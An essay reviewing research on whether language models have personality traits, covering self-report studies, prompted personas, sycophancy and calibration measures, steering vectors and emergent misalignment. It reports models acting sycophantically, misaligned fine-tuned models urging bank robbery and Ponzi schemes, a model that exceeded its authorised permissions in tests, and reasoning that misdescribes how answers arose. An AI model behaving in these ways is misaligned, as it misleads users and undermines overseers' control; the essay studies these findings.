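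Agreeableness had the highest share of associations in the expected direction (62%) and neuroticism the lowest (45%), counting both significant and nonsignificant associations. Neither figure was clearly different from chance. The share appeared somewhat higher in the larger models than in the small ones, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was reliably above chance.

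A Big Five score is not a reliable way to predict how one of these models will behave, but it is less clear that the models lack traits. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, across runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random draw, so a trait that stayed constant from run to run couldn't have correlated with anything. This is a real concern because they also found that post-training makes most of a model's self-reported traits more uniform from run to run.

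Significant associations were also several times more common than the roughly 5% normally expected by chance. The self-reports and the behaviour therefore seem to be connected, even if the connection doesn't follow the human pattern. A radical who thinks models have traits of their own needn't expect it to follow that pattern.

Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt a personality. With an agreeable persona, models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but the persona had little or no effect on their sycophancy, depending on its wording. A self-regulated persona raised the models' self-ratings for self-regulation, and even more for conscientiousness, but did not significantly change their risk-taking.

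### Asking about a specific behaviour

The questionnaire may be part of the problem, because whether someone sees themselves as cautious only roughly predicts how they will play a card game. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Han's, therefore also asked models about their attitudes and intentions towards one behaviour at a time, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The team tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task, first with the questions and the task in one conversation and then in separate conversations.

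Big Five scores predicted nothing, even within a single conversation. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and two of those ran in the wrong direction. The specific questions did much better, at least while the model's answers were still in its prompt:

| Behaviour | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Correlation with self-report, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself between the two set-ups |
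|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Language models are trained to continue text, so they tend to stay consistent with what they have just written. For sycophancy, this seems to fully explain why self-reports correlate with behaviour in the same conversation. Across all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation when self-reports and behaviour came from separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour.

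The honesty results are the strongest support for self-report, though Kocielnik and colleagues regard them as provisional. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model sorted names in a more stereotyped way when it stated a stronger intention to sort them without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. The connection is stable, but a user who relied on the stated intention would be misled.

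The last column also compares runs of one model, so a value near zero may reflect only random variation around a steady tendency. But random variation can't explain the strongly negative values for some models, such as −0.96 for Qwen 235B on sycophancy. For that model, the conditions that produced the most sycophancy when the questions were in view produced the least when they were not.

### Comparing models with one another

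To test models as psychologists test people, researchers need many models and many examples of each one's behavior. Contreras (2026) comes closest to this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He also replaced the human questionnaire with 300 items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

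The behavioural data came from 20 ordinary user prompts, which each model answered five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

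This is stronger evidence against self-report than the earlier studies provide. The human ratings averaged over many answers, so the difficulty of predicting single acts can't explain the result. Nor can questions that don't apply to models, such as ones about parties, because the items concerned what models do. Noise in the ratings limited the correlations Contreras could have found, but the maximum was still between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor.

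The same study also gives the radical position some support. The people and the judge models agreed fairly well about which models were more guarded, bold or responsive, with an average correlation of 0.51. So models behave differently from one another in ways that independent observers can see, even though their self-descriptions don't reflect the differences. A trait has to show in behaviour, but its bearer needn't describe it correctly, just as an arrogant man may rate himself as modest.

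Both groups rated answers to the same 20 prompts, though, so their agreement doesn't show that a model guarded on these prompts would be guarded on others. Researchers also can't simply replace people with judge models. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so anyone relying on the judges alone would have thought the questionnaire worked.

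### What a prompted personality shows

Other researchers have found that personality changes what models do, sometimes dramatically. In these studies, the researchers wrote the personality into the prompt.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, described a personality to each model with a string of adjectives, then gave it standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. The prompt for low conscientiousness told the model to respond as someone "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things. This prompt lowered scores on the safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points in all three models that the paper discusses (GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick), and it lowered general knowledge scores substantially too. The prompt for high extraversion lowered scores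 on a test of truthfulness by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

A model told to be extremely careless will unsurprisingly make mistakes, but another result makes it doubtful that low conscientiousness itself was responsible. When Fitz and colleagues combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points on a test of everyday morality but less than 3 on general knowledge. If carelessness makes a character know less or try less hard, it should still do so when the character is also unkind and anxious. The prompt's wording may have mattered more than the trait it was meant to describe. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single prompt format and that small changes in wording might alter the results.

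In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played ten-round games against programs with fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move.

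When the prompt set agreeableness to 1 out of 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. When it set agreeableness to 5, they cooperated more, and GPT-4o did so even with opponents that exploited it. Changing the other four traits had little effect. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version of the study in *Scientific Reports* concludes that the models didn't behave in a clearly exploitative way even with altered personalities. That conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that models defected in every round against a partner who always cooperated.

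The result looks like predictive validity, but the models may just have been following instructions. The prompt explained that an agreeableness of 1 meant being highly competitive and "strongly prioritizing self-interest", and told the model to choose accordingly. Most human volunteers would also defect if a psychologist told them to play like a ruthless competitor, and this would show that they had understood the instruction. There is a partial parallel in research on people's own traits. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites one study in which agreeable people cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another study it cites, personality predicted choices only when the stakes were real, and the relevant traits were neuroticism and openness.

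Sakai and colleagues found much less support for the claim that a model's own agreeableness predicts how it plays when the prompt doesn't describe its personality. The three models had almost identical agreeableness scores on a questionnaire, between 4.24 and 4.27, yet they played differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo often cooperated with opponents that took advantage of it, while GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. When the researchers put each model's own measured scores into the prompt, GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with opponents that cooperated in return. If an agreeableness of 4.27 had already been guiding its play, adding that score to the prompt should have changed little.

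A radical can reply that the prompt creates a character and that the character has the trait. If so, the description should also affect behaviour it doesn't already dictate. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened only in part. The study gave 17 open models descriptions ranging from fair-minded to ruthless and had them play the ultimatum game with €40. Models proposing a split offered equal shares 91% of the time with the least selfish description and 17% with the most selfish. Models receiving an unequal offer accepted it about 80% of the time whatever their description, although the reasons they gave changed with it.

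This may also explain why Han and colleagues found so little effect of personas. "Ruthless" fairly directly implies choosing the selfish split, whereas "agreeable" doesn't imply either changing or keeping one's mind about a moral dilemma. The drop in truthfulness under high extraversion is a better candidate for an effect that spreads beyond what the description implies, since being outgoing doesn't obviously imply getting facts wrong. But to attribute the drop to extraversion, researchers would have to show that equally long and emphatic descriptions of other kinds don't have the same effect.

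Prompts can still provide indirect evidence of an unprompted disposition. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), prompting models with adjectives such as "cold" and "harsh" greatly changed how they communicated in a team, while "kind" and "warm" had little effect. The paper's explanation is that post-training had already made the models about as cooperative as they could get. If so, the models already behaved agreeably without being prompted to. Researchers can also make a model more agreeable by altering its internal activations. This doesn't require describing the trait in a prompt, and it provides evidence about what causes the behaviour.

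### Traits defined for models

If the problem lies in self-reports, researchers could define traits by what models do and measure that behaviour directly. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work at the company Evolutionairy AI, propose a behavioural profile for each version of a model. It would include sycophancy, resistance to suggestion and calibration, and organisations would use it to decide how far to trust the model with, say, medical or legal work. They argue that a single accuracy score hides differences in these traits, since two models may get the same number of questions right even if one of them gives in whenever a user objects.

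Calibration is the easiest of these to define. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. To measure this, researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 questions and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident on another 50 and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10.

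Suggestibility is how easily misleading information in a prompt leads a model to a false answer. We could ask, for instance, why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for other work) and see whether the model corrects us. Sycophancy is harder to isolate. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin define it as the tendency "to subordinate truth-tracking to user agreement", but a model may change its answer simply because its answers are unstable. A better measure would subtract how often it switches when someone just repeats the question:

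$$S = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{user disagrees}) - P(\text{switch} \mid \text{question repeated})$$

If a model switches its answer 40% of the time when someone disagrees with it and 25% of the time when the question is simply repeated, its sycophancy is 15 percentage points, not 40.

These measures have a large advantage over questionnaires because they record behaviour directly, but each may cover only one kind of behaviour. Fitz and colleagues measured sycophancy by disputing a model's answers to factual questions, while Han and colleagues used moral dilemmas. If sycophancy is a single trait, models that give way on facts should also tend to give way on dilemmas, and perhaps to praise a bad business plan. Neither study checked whether the same models give way in both settings, so sycophancy could be several separate habits rather than one trait.

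Some evidence suggests that sycophancy is part of a broader pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who report that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The researchers trained the models instead of describing a character in the prompt, so their result comes closer to the evidence a radical needs than any of the persona studies. It also suggests that warmth and deferring to users go together in models, as we might expect of agreeableness.

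A sycophancy score that stayed consistent across many kinds of task would satisfy a radical who regards traits as summaries of behaviour, but not one who regards them as causes of it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take no position on whether models have minds and require only that a model's behaviour show detectable regularities. But they also describe dispositions as generating the behaviour, which is a causal claim that regularities alone cannot establish.

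The calculator objection also applies to calibration, since a weather-forecasting program can be consistently well calibrated without having any psychological trait. Sycophancy is a better candidate because it involves responding to what another person thinks. But a researcher would still have to show that the model is responding to the person's opinion and not just to a different answer appearing in the prompt.

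AI companies already use dispositional language for practical purposes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, as "significantly more robust" than its predecessor to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also calls the model its most aligned to date and reports that in tests it was more likely than its predecessor to do only what it was authorised to do. Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

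A strict conservative could report how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in those tests. That frequency matters to a company deciding on a release only if the model would probably do the same elsewhere, so OpenAI had reason to treat the results as evidence of a disposition. It didn't have to decide whether the model wanted anything, or whether a single inner cause caused all the failures. The contrast between the two versions also suggests that such a disposition may not carry over from one version of a model to the next. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can compare its test results with how it would have behaved in public use.

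## Imitation, and evidence from inside the model

If a model behaves agreeably in hundreds of different tasks, however the prompts are worded, someone could still object that it is only imitating an agreeable person. Developers train language models to predict what people write, so we should expect the models to imitate almost any human quality well, whether or not they have it. Philosophers developed this objection long before language models existed, mostly about understanding and intelligence rather than personality.

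### Right answers from the wrong process

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, would tap his hoof fourteen times when someone asked for seven times two. Grzankowski describes how investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with different questioners. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. So a right answer can come from an ability other than the one a test is meant to measure. But better behavioural tests were enough to show this, without evidence from inside the horse.

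In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described an imitation that is harder to detect. In his Chinese Room, a person who knows only English receives written questions in Chinese, looks up the shapes in tables, and copies out the shapes the tables prescribe. The replies are in perfect Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule isn't enough for understanding. A standard reply is that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, doesn't. The room would also be very slow, so a suspicious visitor could still detect the imitation.

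Ned Block's 1981 example, known as Blockhead, doesn't have that weakness. Block argued that only finitely many sensible conversations of a given length are possible, so we can imagine a computer that stores a sensible reply for every point in each of them. It would converse as well as a person just by looking up replies. If we agree that it isn't intelligent, then no behavioural test of limited length can guarantee intelligence.

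Blockhead is a good argument against defining intelligence as intelligent behaviour, but a poor hypothesis about language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point in a 100-token text, there would be $10^{100}$ possible texts, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights can't store replies to all of them, so it must compute most replies from something more general.

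Grzankowski accepts that GPT-4 seems more flexible than a lookup table, but thinks this isn't enough. He uses an example by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and starts answering in their place. The octopus isn't following a script, but according to Grzankowski it isn't sensitive to what the messages mean. Similarly, a soprano's high note can shatter a glass regardless of what the word she is singing means.

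The octopus is much closer to a language model than Blockhead is, but the example assumes its conclusion. To predict the castaways' messages well enough, the octopus might have to learn a good deal about islands and coconuts. Whether a system that learns from text comes to represent what the text is about is a factual question. Othello-GPT suggests that it can, since the model's predicted moves changed when researchers edited its record of the board.

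Imitation is also a weaker objection to traits than to understanding. If a colleague had imitated courtesy towards everyone for forty years without a lapse, most of us would call that colleague courteous. Someone who thinks traits are summaries of acts would have no reason to disagree. Imitation matters when the imitator would behave differently if something changed, as a con man is agreeable only until he has the money. Someone who objects that a model merely imitates agreeableness should therefore be able to say when the agreeable behaviour would stop.

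### Grzankowski's argument

Grzankowski criticises Microsoft researchers' claim that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. He objects to the assumptions that tests good enough for children are good enough for language models, and that intelligent-looking behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Shared ancestry and similar brains help us rule out mindless mimicry in children and crows. Language models lack these similarities to us, so Grzankowski regards their passing the same test as much weaker evidence of intelligence. He concludes that researchers must look for the missing evidence in how the model produces its answers.

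We can express this with probabilities, although Grzankowski doesn't. If $I$ is the hypothesis that the system is intelligent and $M$ that it is a mimic, then

$$\frac{P(I \mid \text{pass})}{P(M \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(I)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid I)}{P(\text{pass} \mid M)}$$

The first ratio on the right is high for a child because of shared ancestry. For a language model, we have to rely on the second ratio, which is often close to 1 because a good mimic would also pass the test. If an intelligent model would pass 90% of the time and a mimic 80%, a pass moves even odds to only about 1.1 to 1 in favor of intelligence.

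None of this implies that silicon can't be intelligent, and Grzankowski is open to a kind of intelligence unlike ours. He wants researchers to decide what an intelligent process for a task would involve, then look for it. His first example is a study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went shopping and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can complete it with "Mary". A competent reader does this by knowing who is giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers traced the model's answer to a simpler procedure: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. Grzankowski considers this pattern matching rather than linguistic competence.

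We can also use the inner process to predict where the behaviour is likely to fail. In "Mary and John went to the shops, but Mary lost her purse, so John gave some money to", both names occur twice. A model that used only this procedure would have no name left, though a competent reader would still say "Mary".

Another of his examples involves something close to a trait. Two models that decide on mortgages both reject every Hispanic American applicant. One responds to an irrelevant property that, by an extraordinary coincidence, picks out the same people, while the other represents ethnicity and uses it. Both models are unacceptable, but Grzankowski says that only the second implements bigotry. A conservative could correctly reply that further tests would distinguish the models once the coincidence ended, but a bank would want to know which one it had before then.

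The argument's weak point is its last step, because finding a process doesn't settle whether that process is intelligent. Grzankowski doesn't claim to have a complete account of what makes a process intelligent. People may also use shortcuts much like GPT-2's more often than they realise.

### Whether rich behaviour is enough

Van Rooij and Guest (2026) make a related argument against inferring minds from matching behaviour in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them. A model that predicts what people will say likewise doesn't explain why they say it. Even a match between a model's internal activity and brain data wouldn't show that the two work alike, since the parts of a digital clock and an analogue clock can correlate closely although their mechanisms are entirely different.

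This is a strong argument against replacing human participants with models, which is van Rooij and Guest's main concern. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks models have traits, because both clocks tell the time even though their mechanisms differ. A radical who believes that agreeableness can have different mechanisms in people and models needs evidence that a model has it, but not that the mechanism is the human one.

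Van Rooij and Guest also call current systems "decoys" that only look like minds. Van Rooij argues, in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that no amount of training could bring them to human-level cognition. This claim rests on a mathematical argument that the resources needed to learn human-like cognition across all domains would grow impossibly fast. Even if the argument is correct, we can't infer from it whether a model is agreeable, because agreeableness requires far less than human-level cognition.

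Interpretationists reject the demand for inner evidence because they think suitably rich behaviour is enough for a system to have beliefs and desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts two projects from the 1970s for interpreting a person from scratch. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, while David Lewis started from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers reports that philosophers have gradually moved away from the behaviour-only approach.

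Blockhead is the obvious difficulty for interpretationism. An interpretationist can accept that Blockhead would have beliefs, which few people find plausible, or say that the theory applies only to systems that could exist. The second answer seems reasonable for practical purposes, since nobody will have to decide whether to trust a Blockhead. But "suitably rich" is a demanding condition, because the description must also explain how models answer when researchers make a container transparent or change one word in a moral scenario. An interpretationist therefore has no more reason than anyone else to trust a 50-item questionnaire.

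### Could an outsider have forecast the result?

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber turn the worry about imitation into a test. Their alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out every explanation of a machine's behaviour except a process it shares with people. For language models, the most important alternative is that the model is extending patterns from its training text.

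They apply it to a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 normally scored in the range for little or no anxiety. After it was given a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, its score rose to the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell partway back. The researchers interpreted the fall as an effect of the relaxation exercise. But GPT-4's training data included many clinical textbooks and first-person reports, so it could have produced the same scores without anything resembling anxiety.

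Schulz and Scheuber therefore asked models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted both the direction and the approximate size of the rise and the fall. All three said they didn't know the study. We would therefore expect roughly GPT-4's result from any system that had read the literature, and we can't determine from it whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state.

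A model that shared the human process would give the same answers, so a correct forecast isn't evidence that the state is absent. It means only that the second ratio in the equation above is close to 1. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. A failed forecast like this doesn't prove that there is a state, but they regard it as a reason to study what happens inside Claude.

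The criterion is stricter than the one we apply to a friend, whose generosity we don't doubt just because we can predict it. The reason is that a language model has a second route to the predicted answer. An experiment by Olsson and Phelps shows why the route can matter even for people. Some volunteers received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive one, and some were told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the group that had only been told about the shock did not respond.

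A forecast works when a prompt induces the state, because other models can read the prompt. For cases where training has changed the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model from before that training, given the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way, reading about the behaviour was enough to produce it.

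They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. No study of a model trained on text had used either test. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 coded the studies, and GPT-6 Astra, working independently, classified 41 of them the same way. The criterion is demanding and concerns induced states rather than lasting traits, but the same reasoning applies to a self-description. If other models can predict an assistant's questionnaire answers from the fact that it is a polite chatbot, the answers are weak evidence about that assistant in particular.

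Altering the model's internal activity avoids part of the problem. The prompt stays the same, so extrapolation from the prompt can't explain why the behaviour changes.

### Finding a direction for a trait

At each layer of a language model, the activations for a token form a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts and ways of behaving correspond to directions in this space. If agreeableness has such a direction, moving the point along it should make the model more agreeable. Changing activations in this way is called steering.

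Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors provides a simple way to find such directions. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, software generates contrasting responses, some that show the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups:

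$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation, $h'$ is the activation after steering, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, if activations had only two dimensions and averaged (5, 1) for agreeable responses and (2, 1) for disagreeable ones, the vector would be (3, 0). Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ would then change an activation of (3, 4) to (4.5, 4), and a negative $\alpha$ would move it the other way. Researchers can also measure how far the model's activations lie along the vector without steering, which lets them monitor the trait or notice when further training has shifted it.

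A later team extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each dimension, and found that adding vectors together combined the traits. This is more interesting than a questionnaire score because the researchers change something inside the model, and the prompt no longer has to say "be agreeable". But they used a description of the trait to extract the vector, so it may capture what the model has learned about agreeable characters, or simply a polite choice of words.

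To show that a direction is specific to agreeableness, researchers need to compare it with random directions of the same size and check that steering with it doesn't damage unrelated abilities. They also need to test behaviour they didn't use to find the direction. If they extracted it from friendly conversation, for example, it should also affect how the model handles disputes. These requirements are in some tension, because a trait should affect many kinds of behaviour, while a specific intervention shouldn't affect everything.

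The label can also suggest a wider effect than the intervention has. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edit affected more than one sentence, but not everything that a change of belief would normally affect.

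It is particularly hard to know whose state a direction represents when that state is an emotion. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for sadness in Claude 3 Sonnet, but a model needs some representation of sadness to continue a story about a funeral. Schulz and Scheuber audited 25 studies of emotion and mental disorder in language models and found that only three altered the model's weights or activations directly. They note that researchers usually compute steering vectors from texts about an emotion or from responses that express it. Steering can change a model's choices while leaving its skills intact, which is good evidence that a disposition has changed, but that disposition may belong to a sad character the model has learned to portray.

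### The toxic persona

The most detailed evidence comes from research on models that developers didn't ask to play a character. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers had a similar effect.

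To find the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of components:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, $f_k$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions, nearly all of them inactive at any one time. Wang and colleagues used 44 test questions to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

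The strongest direction was one they call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. The direction was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions.

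The ten directions also had different effects. The toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas a direction for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on absurdly bad advice showed more activity in a direction for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. If steering had simply damaged GPT-4o, we would expect much less difference between the directions.

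Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions to find the directions and to measure their main effect, so the directions could be partly tailored to those questions. But the effects extended to a broader set of prompts. When the team searched using only the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcastic directions were still among the 100 whose activity rose most.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar directions in four open models. Steering an aligned model along just one of these directions made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the opposite way brought them almost back to normal. So the result isn't limited to GPT-4o.

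This is much better evidence for an inner cause than correlations between questionnaire answers. If bad car advice and encouragement to rob banks had unrelated causes, we would have little reason to expect training on one to produce the other. A shared internal variable explains why they go together, and a psychologist who believes that traits are causes would expect to find one. The new behaviour also persists across conversations, because the training changes the weights.

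The misalignment can also disappear quickly. In the model trained on insecure code, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and a similarly small amount of training on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A person's character would hardly seem lasting if it changed so easily. However, a model's weights don't change unless someone trains it further, so the disposition could last indefinitely.

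A further complication is that ordinary GPT-4o has the toxic direction too. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues couldn't have used it to make the model malicious. Having a direction for a trait is therefore different from having the trait. Researchers would also need to know how active the direction normally is. For model $m$, they could estimate its average activity over $n$ varied situations:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{mi}\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

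A model might represent cruelty clearly and still have a low value of $a_m$ in nearly every conversation. Even a high average would need interpretation, because a model that mostly wrote crime novels might have one too.

### What a model is ready to say

The persona studies show how a model's manner changes, but little about how it thinks. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their inspiration is global workspace theory, according to which most of the brain's processing is automatic and only a small part becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control.

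Their tool is the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it measures how an activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged across many contexts. In simplified form, if $z_w$ is the later score for word $w$, the lens estimates

$$J_w = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial h}\right]$$

This is how much the score for $w$ rises, on average, when the activation changes slightly in each direction. An activation along $J_w$ makes the model more likely to use $w$, even if not immediately. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

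In an example from Anthropic, which did the work, Claude can use the concept of France to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent once the concept is active in its J-space. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, apparently doesn't depend on the J-space.

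This bears directly on Grzankowski's question about how a model produces its answers. A representation of France that can serve several purposes is much less like a lookup table than the name-matching procedure in GPT-2. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with global workspace theory. But they say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't a fully independent check. The findings also don't settle whether the model is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that they show neither subjective experience nor its absence.

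The connection with traits is less direct, because agreeableness is supposed to be a property of the model, whereas France is something a model can represent. If habits such as agreeing or adding caveats mostly arise outside the J-space, a model might have little information to describe them with. This could help explain why models' self-descriptions match their behaviour so poorly, but researchers would have to test it by looking for the same habits inside and outside the J-space.

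### A cause, but of whose behaviour?

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities. He argues that finding concepts inside a model isn't enough to understand it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes an earthquake has occurred is very different from one whose goal is an earthquake.

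The long-term aim is a "thought log". For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers allows simple versions of these attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat could have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. Nobody can yet produce such a log for a language model. Current methods are better at finding concepts than propositions and reveal very little about goals. A model's written reasoning resembles a thought log but often misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

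Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "sycophancy". It is active when the model is being sycophantic, but he points out that someone can flatter without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. The feature may therefore mark a disposition rather than represent a concept. If so, it is better evidence for the radical position on traits than a representation of the concept would be.

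A direction linked to agreeableness could represent a goal of getting along with the user, the fact that the user is agreeable, or an agreeable character in a story. It could also mark the model's own agreeable behaviour without representing anything. Chalmers says that theories of mental content usually rely on what activates a state and what the state then causes. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask a model to write insulting dialogue for a rude landlord while remaining helpful to the user. If activity along the direction changed only with the landlord's lines, the direction would seem to represent the character. If it changed with how the model treated the user, the direction would be a better candidate for a trait of the assistant.

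Both kinds of evidence suggest that the toxic persona is a character. Wang and colleagues found that the direction was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions by giving it a role. Steering produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Some of the misaligned o3-mini models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning, although such reasoning may not reliably show what caused their behaviour. The researchers conclude that the direction represents a simulated character with consistent traits. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of the directions in their models and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

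So there is good evidence that a variable inside the model causes a broad pattern of behaviour. But the variable may still represent a villain, a character the model plays when something activates that representation. Conservatives can accept all the experimental results and say that these results explain how models imitate people so well.

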